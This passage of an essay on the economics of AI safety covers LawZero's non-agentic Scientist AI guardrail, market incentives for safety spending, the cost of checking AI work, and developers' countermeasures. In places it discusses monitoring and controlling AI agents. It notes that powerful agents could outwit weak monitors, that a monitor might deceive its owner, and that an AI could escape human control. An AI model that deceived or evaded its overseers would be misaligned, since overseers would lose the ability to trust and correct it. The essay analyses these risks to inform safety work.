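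Some users, however, were willing to accept autonomy without control. The payroll company Gusto adopted the automated checks because constant approval requests were pushing its engineers to turn off permission checks entirely. These engineers already wanted autonomy, and the automated checks made it safer. Human approval still matters where mistakes could be serious, and Anthropic advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

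None of these products brings AI systems closer to legal independence. Buyers accept an unattended agent partly because they can restrict it or shut it down, and a legally independent agent could refuse both.

The evidence that control increases autonomy comes mainly from companies that sell both, and it does not compare customers who had the new controls with similar customers who lacked them. Anthropic's measurements of running time cover the months before it released its automated checks. It could learn more by comparing how long its agents ran before and after the August change, both for teams whose administrators had already fixed a different setting and for everyone else. If control encourages autonomy, running times should have risen more for everyone else, although the teams with a fixed setting may also be more cautious.

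## Scientist AI, a non-agentic design paid for by donors

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, is trying to build a highly intelligent system that is not an agent, which Barak's view implies is possible. He and his colleagues proposed the design, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) as a safer alternative to agents. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop it.

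### How the predictor is meant to work

Developers train today's language models to continue human text and then reward them for answers that people like. Bengio, in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a 2025 talk, compares this to training an actor, first to imitate people and then to please them. He would rather train something like a psychologist, who tries to explain why people say what they say. The design has four parts:

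1. Software rewrites the training text to separate facts from claims. If a job candidate says "I agree with you", the data record only that the candidate said it. Direct measurements, completed computations and proven statements count as facts. LawZero calls this step contextualisation.
2. A neural network called the Predictor learns to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, given other statements. When the data record that someone made a claim, the Predictor has to consider the truth of the claim as one possible explanation.
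3. For harder questions, a second model called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor estimates the probability of each, and the system averages over several explanations.
4. Ordinary software that people can inspect decides what to do with the answer. It withholds the answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by a set factor or more.

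The Predictor's target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that results from updating a starting estimate on all the data. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new drug has a 30% chance of working and its maker announces that it works. The maker would say so 90% of the time if it were true and 60% if it were false, so the announcement raises the probability only to 39%. An independent trial then shows a benefit, which would happen 80% of the time if the drug works and 10% if it does not. This raises the probability to 84%. A system that had learned to imitate the maker would have repeated that the drug works.

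LawZero aims to keep the Predictor from having goals by restricting how it is trained, a rule it calls *consequence invariance*. The Predictor's answers are scored only against a fixed set of data, never against what happens after someone uses them. A system rewarded when its forecasts came true might learn to predict bank runs, because such a forecast can cause one. The rule also bars developers from choosing between two versions of the Predictor by how well each performed after release. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, but its training does not reward it for causing one effect rather than another.

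### The safety case of July 2026

The restriction removes one source of hidden goals, but training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that this is very unlikely. They consider harms that would require the Predictor to underestimate danger many times in a coordinated way, such as helping an AI system escape human control.

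Their argument sorts all possible Predictors into groups according to how far their answers are from the Bayesian posterior. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and let *C* be the most by which training can multiply that share within a group. At every point in training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

The bound holds because, after training, dangerous Predictors make up at most *C* × *R* of each group, and therefore at most that share overall. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the risk is at most one in a million. If *C* is instead a billion, the bound is 1, which doesn't limit the risk.

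The safety case therefore depends on both numbers being small. Bengio and colleagues expect *C* to be small because training contains no signal that points towards harmful consequences. To show why *R* should be small, they imagine a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 10,000 risky replies, 100 for each user. If 1% of Predictors in a group would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

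That figure is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume that the errors are independent. They might well be linked. If a single blind spot caused all 10,000, the share could be as high as 1%, and training would only have to multiply it a hundredfold to make the bound useless. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute *R* or *C* directly in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one group could disprove a claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not confirm it.

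They also offer a simpler argument that does not need *C*. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach the Bayesian posterior, so it will be safe if the posterior reflects the relevant dangers. Whether it does depends on the data, and the theorem does not show that the data are good enough. The safety case also does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the Predictor.

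Much of the system also remains to be built. The paper sets out what contextualisation must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it, and it leaves tests of its main assumptions to future work. In one experiment described on LawZero's research page, researchers disturbed the internal activity of existing open models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on one sentence. The models could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. This result is relevant to whether a model can detect that it is in training, but the experiment does not test Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

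### From donors to governments

LawZero started with nearly $30 million and 15 researchers, according to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*. Its backers included Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. The Gates Foundation added a grant in August 2025, and by April 2026 the total was about $35 million.

In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million, or a little over US$200 million. The full amount would be about six times what donors had given by April. Taxpayers will therefore probably pay for most of the engineering that builds on the donor-funded theory.

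The governments are paying for more than safety. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) lists LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation under an alliance meant to make both countries less dependent on foreign technology. A design that offered safety but did not support domestic industry might have attracted less money.

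Even the larger sum is small for this field. At public prices, LawZero's launch funding would have paid for only two efforts like OpenAI's $15 million work on the Clay Institute's prize problems. Training a Scientist AI as large as the leading models would cost billions of dollars. The biggest companies' capital spending is even larger, but it is a poor comparison for a research budget because it buys data centres that last for years and mostly serve customers.

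### Guardrail or replacement

LawZero first wants to use Scientist AI as a *guardrail*, a system that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Bengio argues that a guardrail must predict well but does not need goals. Companies already use models to monitor other AIs, but he expects powerful agents to outwit weak monitors. He also thinks a monitor that was itself a powerful agent might deceive its owner.

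A guardrail becomes more valuable as agents spread. In the earlier invented example, an agent with a $1 automated check gained the company $16 a task. If Scientist AI could check each task for $2 and catch 99% of failures instead of 90%, the gain would rise to $17.70. The extra $1.70 a task adds up to $1,700 over 1,000 tasks and $170 million over 100 million. This suggests that plentiful agents strengthen the private case for investing in the guardrail, as long as the additional losses it prevents exceed its extra cost over existing monitors.

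Scientist AI could also replace agents, but companies would then have a financial incentive not to use it. If it only recommended each step and a person spent $15 of time per task carrying the steps out, the company would keep at most $5 of the $20 saved on each task, compared with $16 for the agent with an ordinary monitor. This is Gwern's point that customers want the job done. The cheaper agents become, the less a company would pay for a system that leaves the work to people. This is again an inference, but private investors would have little reason to fund Scientist AI as a replacement for agents unless the law made companies pay for the harm their agents caused to others.

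The same conflict arises in AI research. Bengio most urgently asks companies to stop designing the next generation of AI with systems they cannot trust. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes Scientist AI as a research tool that could propose hypotheses in medicine, climate science and AI safety. It would help human researchers, but a company that already runs thousands of agents as researchers would have to accept slower work to get more trustworthy results.

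Bengio has extended the design in response to demand for agents. In April 2026 he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that, after the guardrail, he wants to build an agent from the same honest predictor. Software would use the predictor to estimate how likely each action is to both achieve the user's goal and meet a safety goal, then choose an action based on those estimates. Such an agent could compete for the same customers as existing agents. Bengio believes similar mathematics can show that it is safe, but the July paper does not include such an argument.

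### Why LawZero is a nonprofit

Bengio writes in *Introducing LawZero* that he wanted an organisation that would put safety ahead of commercial goals, because competition between companies and between countries rewards speed over caution. He also told the Financial Times that he doubted companies such as OpenAI would stay true to their original missions. At its launch, LawZero said its nonprofit form would protect it from both market and government pressure. It now mentions only market pressure on its home page, and the new funding gives two governments considerable influence if they choose to use it.

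A simpler explanation for the lack of commercial interest is that nobody has shown that the design works. Wiblin suggested to Bengio that if Scientist AI were likely to be more capable, as Bengio hopes, companies would already be investing in it. Bengio answered that companies did not really understand it, partly because he had not yet published the mathematics. He said they could afford to try it, but fierce competition kept them focused on small improvements to their current methods. Wiblin pointed out that a leading company would fall behind its main rival if it moved 20% of its staff to a project that failed.

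These two explanations overlap, because an unproven design is riskier to pursue when rivals are close behind. LawZero's finances don't help to tell them apart. LawZero is a nonprofit with no shares to sell, so its lack of investors doesn't show that investors turned it down. Less than a month after releasing the safety case, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources. But Nvidia sells chips to almost anyone who trains large models, so its donation is weak evidence of whether AI developers want the product.

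Lack of proof is enough to explain why companies have stayed away so far, without assuming that cheap agents put them off. When Bengio spoke to Wiblin, companies had neither a published safety case nor a working product to judge. The demonstrations planned for 2027 could better test whether cheap agents matter too. If lack of proof is the only obstacle, successful demonstrations should bring in private money for both the guardrail and the version that cannot act. If cheap agents are also an obstacle, companies should buy the guardrail but still show little interest in the other version.

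### Whether it could keep up

Some critics doubt that a system that does not act can be good at science. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a system can learn only correlations from observation, and that it has to intervene in the world or start with assumptions about causes to learn what causes what. The post concludes that LawZero would always trail laboratories that let their AI explore. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, since causes generally come before effects and people usually describe causes correctly.

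Bengio and colleagues plan to train the Predictor partly on measurements from medical studies and other experiments, and later versions can be trained on new results. An experiment reveals causes no matter who runs it, so barring the Predictor from running its own seems more likely to slow its learning about causes than to prevent it. The delay could still be a serious commercial disadvantage.

The same post warns that if someone asked how to cure cancer, Scientist AI might recommend building an agent to find the cure. The guardrail is meant to withhold such an answer if the Predictor forecasts that it would lead to harm. But Bengio accepts that someone could remove the guardrail, and he argues that technical safety has to come with international agreements on how countries use AI.

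Another objection is that a model's answers may not match what it has learned internally, a problem known as *eliciting latent knowledge*. A Predictor could in principle contain a hidden goal and still give reasonable explanations. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer has to put its reasoning into sentences, and that training penalises inconsistent probabilities. They concede this solves only part of the problem, because some of what a model has learned may be impossible to put into words.

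Time may be the greatest difficulty. LawZero expects its first demonstrations two years after its launch, while companies release stronger agents every few months. Bengio told Wiblin that LawZero could reuse most of the data and techniques behind existing models, which should save time and money. He also argued that even a 1% chance of human extinction would justify trying several approaches, even if none were guaranteed to work. That is a good reason for a government or a charity to fund a long shot, but a private investor would receive almost none of the value of preventing a catastrophe.

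## When firms pay for safety and oversight

Most AI failures fall far short of catastrophe, and many lose money for the company that uses the system. For example, a travel agency may lose a customer if its chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how much companies would spend to prevent such failures.

### Who pays when a model fails

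In Tsoy's model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. Only the firms lose money when the language model fails, through fines or a damaged reputation, because the provider does not fully control how they use it. The provider and the firms can each pay for extra safety training. The provider's training helps every firm, while a firm's own training helps only that firm but fits its needs better.

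A firm's loss from failures is

*Ab* ÷ *N*^*β*

where *N* is the number of safety examples behind its model, *b* is how costly failures are, *A* is how much the firm's profit falls when its costs rise, and *β* is how quickly training reduces failures. If each example costs *λ*, the firm does best with

*N* = (*βAb*/*λ*)^(1/(1 + *β*))

Suppose, with invented figures, that *β* is 1, *Ab* is $100 million and an example costs $100. The firm then wants 1,000 examples. It spends $100,000 on them and loses another $100,000 to failures. Another 1,000 examples would cost $100,000 and prevent only $50,000 of losses.

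The provider loses nothing when the model fails, but it can still profit from making the model safer. If the provider's own training is worth 250 examples to each firm, a firm needs to buy only 750 and saves $25,000, so it will accept a higher fee. If ten firms each pay the provider half of this saving, it collects $125,000 for training that costs it $62,500 in this example. Training worth 500 examples would bring in $250,000 but also cost $250,000, because general training fits each firm's needs less and less well as the provider does more of it. The provider would make no profit, so it stops at 250.

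The provider and the firms together would gain $62,500 if the provider went on to 500. But each firm negotiates its fee separately, after the provider has done the training, and the provider receives only part of what the firms save. Tsoy finds that the provider trains more if it charges a subscription than if it charges by the token. A charge per token raises the cost of everything a firm sells, which leaves less of the saving for the provider to collect.

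### Competition and scale

A firm with fewer failures has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. The firm gains when those customers switch, but the industry as a whole does not. Competing firms therefore tend to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. In the numerical example, ten firms selling moderately similar products would each want 1,000 examples, although 500 each would maximise their joint profit.

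Competition also reduces the profits that safety protects. In a market of fixed size, going from two such firms to ten cuts the training each firm wants by about a third. The provider wants to do more training as the number of firms grows, because more customers benefit from its work. With enough customers, it may do so much that the firms do none.

Tsoy assumes that accidents increase in proportion to use. If cheap AI labour leads the firm in the example to use AI for 100 times as much work, the firm wants ten times as much safety training. In Acemoglu's terms, this kind of safety is labour-complementing. The failure rate falls by 90%, but the firm's total loss from failures still rises tenfold, to $1 million, because the AI does so much more work.

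### Audits, fines and subsidies

The same example shows how government policies would change the amount of safety training behind each firm's model.

| Policy | Examples behind each firm's model | Effect on costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | – |
| Require at least 1,500 in each firm's model | 1,500 | Firms pay for more training |
| Require the provider to supply the equivalent of 500 | 1,000 | Provider pays more, firms pay less |
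| Fines that quadruple the cost of failures | 2,000 | Firms pay for training and fines |
| Subsidy for half of firms' training costs | About 1,410 | Taxpayers share the cost |

Auditing the provider does not make the final products safer in this case, because the firms cut their own training by the amount the provider adds. The rule would have an effect only if it required more than 1,000 from the provider. Auditing the firms works better, and it costs each of them only about $17,000 net, since $50,000 of extra training prevents $33,000 of losses. But if a rule is too strict, firms may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market.

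In the model, moving existing liability from the firms to the provider only raises the provider's fee by enough to cover it. New liability increases safety spending if training can prevent most of the harm. Otherwise, it mainly makes AI less profitable, which gives the firms and the provider less reason to invest in AI.

These results are theoretical. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that regulators enforce the rules perfectly and that no firm can use AI to drive the others out of business. The last assumption is less plausible for powerful agents than for booking chatbots.

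### Work that is cheap to do and expensive to check

In Tsoy's model, a company can buy as much safety as it wants at a fixed price. Human attention is harder to buy in bulk. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI is making work cheap to do while checking it stays expensive. More computing power and knowledge reduce the cost of doing a task. The cost of checking it is

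wage of the expert × time until mistakes show ÷ experience of the expert

A compiler reports a programming error within milliseconds, but an investor may need years to learn whether an investment was good. Until then, someone remains responsible for any undiscovered mistake. Experienced people can often judge sooner, but they charge more. For example, an expert who works twice as fast for three times the wage costs 50% more per check.

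Catalini and colleagues sort tasks by these two costs:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap for AI to do** | "Safe Industrial Zone" | "Runaway Risk Zone" |
| **Expensive for AI to do** | "Human Artisan Zone" | "Pure Tacit Zone" |

The first popular AI products generated chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. Catalini and colleagues expect longer tasks to move more work into the Runaway Risk Zone. They also expect a shortage of people who can check that work, because experts learn by doing the junior work that AI now takes over. They cite a study that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This fits their prediction, but it will take years to see whether the fall leads to fewer experts.

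The claim that checking stays scarce is partly a matter of definition. Catalini and colleagues count any check a computer can perform, such as running a standard test on a piece of code, as ordinary work that AI can do, so "checking" means only what machines cannot yet check. Lean's verification of the Navier–Stokes proof shows that the set of such tasks can shrink even for very difficult work. The argument for scarcity is strongest where nobody can specify a good result in advance.

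### When companies skip the check

Whether a company pays for a check depends on how much of the damage it would bear. The agent in the earlier invented example saves $20 a task, but one task in 1,000 goes wrong and causes $30,000 of damage. A person can check each task for $15 and catch 95% of these failures. Suppose no automated check is available and some of the damage falls on people outside the company.

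| Damage the company bears | Company's gain per task, no check | Company's gain per task, person checks | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | −$10 | $3.50 | Check |
| $20,000 | $0 | $4.00 | Check |
| $10,000 | $10 | $4.50 | Skip the check |
| $0 | $20 | $5.00 | Skip the check |

When everyone's losses are counted, an unchecked task always loses $10 and a checked one always gains $3.50. The company still skips the check if it bears less than about $15,800 of the damage.

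Cheaper AI labour doesn't change that threshold, but it makes many small tasks worth doing. Suppose an agent saves $8 on a task but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing damage, of which the company would bear $5,000. Running the agent unchecked gains the company $3 on average, and a $15 check would turn that gain into a loss. The amount of unchecked work can therefore grow quickly even if the company still checks everything important.

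If the company bears the damage, plentiful AI labour gives it a strong reason to make checking cheaper, as the Habakkuk hypothesis predicts. Catalini and colleagues therefore advise companies to treat checking as a central part of production.

Companies can also save on checks by reorganising the work. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) model an AI system that does several steps in a row while a person checks only the last. If each check costs $15, checking a five-step chain costs $15 instead of $75. But mistakes can build up. If each step is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, all five are right only about 90% of the time. Some users accept this risk. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen note that people who delegate coding to Gas Town, a program that coordinates many agents, do not intend to review the code line by line.

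Automated checks avoid the human bottleneck, but Catalini and colleagues warn that one AI system may miss the same mistakes as another. In the original version of the example, where the company bears all the damage, a second model costs $1 a task and beats the human checker if it catches more than about 48% of failures. If it shares the agent's blind spots and catches only 30%, the company loses $2 a task. A company that believed the rate was 90% would expect to gain $16 a task and might not discover its error until after several expensive failures.

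### How developers at IBM handle risk

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM about how they make such choices. All of them had tried to reduce the risks of an agent they worked on. The developers first completed a questionnaire about which risks applied to their product. In interviews of about an hour, they ranked five of those risks and explained the order. They then drew a "bow-tie" diagram of one risk, with its causes on one side, its consequences on the other and the team's countermeasures in between.

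The developers prioritised risks that threatened the product's success, such as poor performance, lost users and breaches of regulations. They gave less attention to wider effects such as job losses. One developer ranked leaks of personal data highly because clients always worried about them. Another postponed work on the risk that an agent would exploit its users' trust, because that risk came much later in the product plan.

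Many of the countermeasures worked by making the agent less of an agent:

| Countermeasure | Developers who described it (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Limit how freely the agent adapts, for example with a fixed workflow | 15 |
| Check the agent's actions, often with another model | 14 |
| Restrict its tools | 8 |
| Require a person's approval or review | 7 |
| Give it easier goals | 5 |

Twelve developers described a trade-off between reducing risk and keeping the agent useful, and 22 mentioned the extra engineering work. Seventeen worried that the safeguards were unreliable, often because they ran on the same kind of AI as the agent. One said that with a second model, "you are introducing another point of failure".

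These findings qualify the evidence that control helps firms sell autonomous agents. A fixed workflow makes an agent safer by removing some of the flexibility that customers wanted. Making the agent's actions reversible lets it keep working alone, but some actions, such as sending a payment, may be irreversible. Developers who lack good ways to reverse an agent's actions have to fix its workflow instead, and 13 of the 35 complained that mature safeguards did not exist.

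The counts show what developers brought up in conversation, not how much IBM spends. Everyone in the sample worked for one large company and had experience reducing risks, so developers elsewhere may do less.

### What Moonshot gave up

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI reduced the hacking ability of one of its models, mainly to protect people who are not its customers. Moonshot publishes the weights of its models, the numbers that make up a trained system, so anyone can download and run the models. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. Moonshot then used its own test of exploiting real software flaws to compare the model with a version trained with that material included.

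| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, a much smaller loss than removing the ability to hack. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. The scores fit that aim, since the uncut version would have beaten DeepSeek's model and the released one falls just short of it.

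*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) calls Moonshot's description of the cuts frank but notes that it appears in a launch announcement rather than a technical report. Outsiders can test the released model, but only Moonshot has both versions and can measure the effect of the cuts.

Tsoy's model would not predict this decision, because most victims of a cyberattack do not buy from Moonshot. But the company had other reasons to be careful. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) links the announcement to growing fears of AI-powered hacking. According to the US standards agency NIST, British and American government testers had found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In July the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and a reputation for helping hackers could have brought further restrictions.

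The cuts probably reduced Moonshot's sales very little. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promotes the model's advances in coding, 3D modelling and financial research. The released model scored 65.7% on one test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai, another Chinese developer, instead held back that model's weights for two weeks of safety testing with outside partners. Neither company had to give up an ability that most of its customers were paying for.

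### Harms that buyers do not pay to avoid

Developers have a commercial reason to fix an agent that deletes customers' files, because customers can refuse to buy it. Someone whose bank account is emptied by a stranger's AI agent can't apply that pressure, because they are not its customer. Tsoy's basic measure of welfare leaves out direct harm from accidents, but an extension adds harm to consumers that firms do not pay for, and the same calculation can include harm to anyone else. In the earlier example, each firm wants 1,000 safety examples regardless of the harm to other people, but the best number for society depends on that harm.

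| Harm to others for each $1 that failures cost the firm | Best number of examples for society |
|---|---|
| $0 | About 970 |
| $1 | About 1,320 |
| $10 | About 3,010 |

When no one else is harmed, competition makes the firms spend slightly too much on safety. When others suffer $10 of harm for every $1 the firms lose, the firms buy only a third of the training they should. These results apply to harm that training can prevent. If some harm is unavoidable, making the product safer may also make it cheaper and more popular, which exposes more people to the remaining harm.

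Liability makes the company count these losses as its own. In the earlier table, if a rule made the company pay for all $30,000 of damage, it would hire the human checker. Regulation already has some similar effect. Eleven of the IBM developers prioritized risks that could bring legal or financial penalties, and Lee and colleagues mention the European Union's data protection law and AI Act as reasons to act.

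But a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose one worth $50 billion has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $50 million, so even full liability would give it no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. It is also hard to sue over harm that nobody can trace to a particular agent. For such risks, rules that require safety measures before release matter more than payments afterwards.

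Enforcing those rules requires people who can tell whether a system is safe. Tsoy assumes that audits work perfectly, but Catalini and colleagues give reasons to expect a shortage of qualified checkers. Governments would have to compete with AI companies to hire them. Catalini and colleagues recommend standard incident reports and records of what agents did, which would make audits cheaper and help insurers price the risk. An insurer that charged more for unchecked agents would give a company a reason to check them before anyone was hurt.
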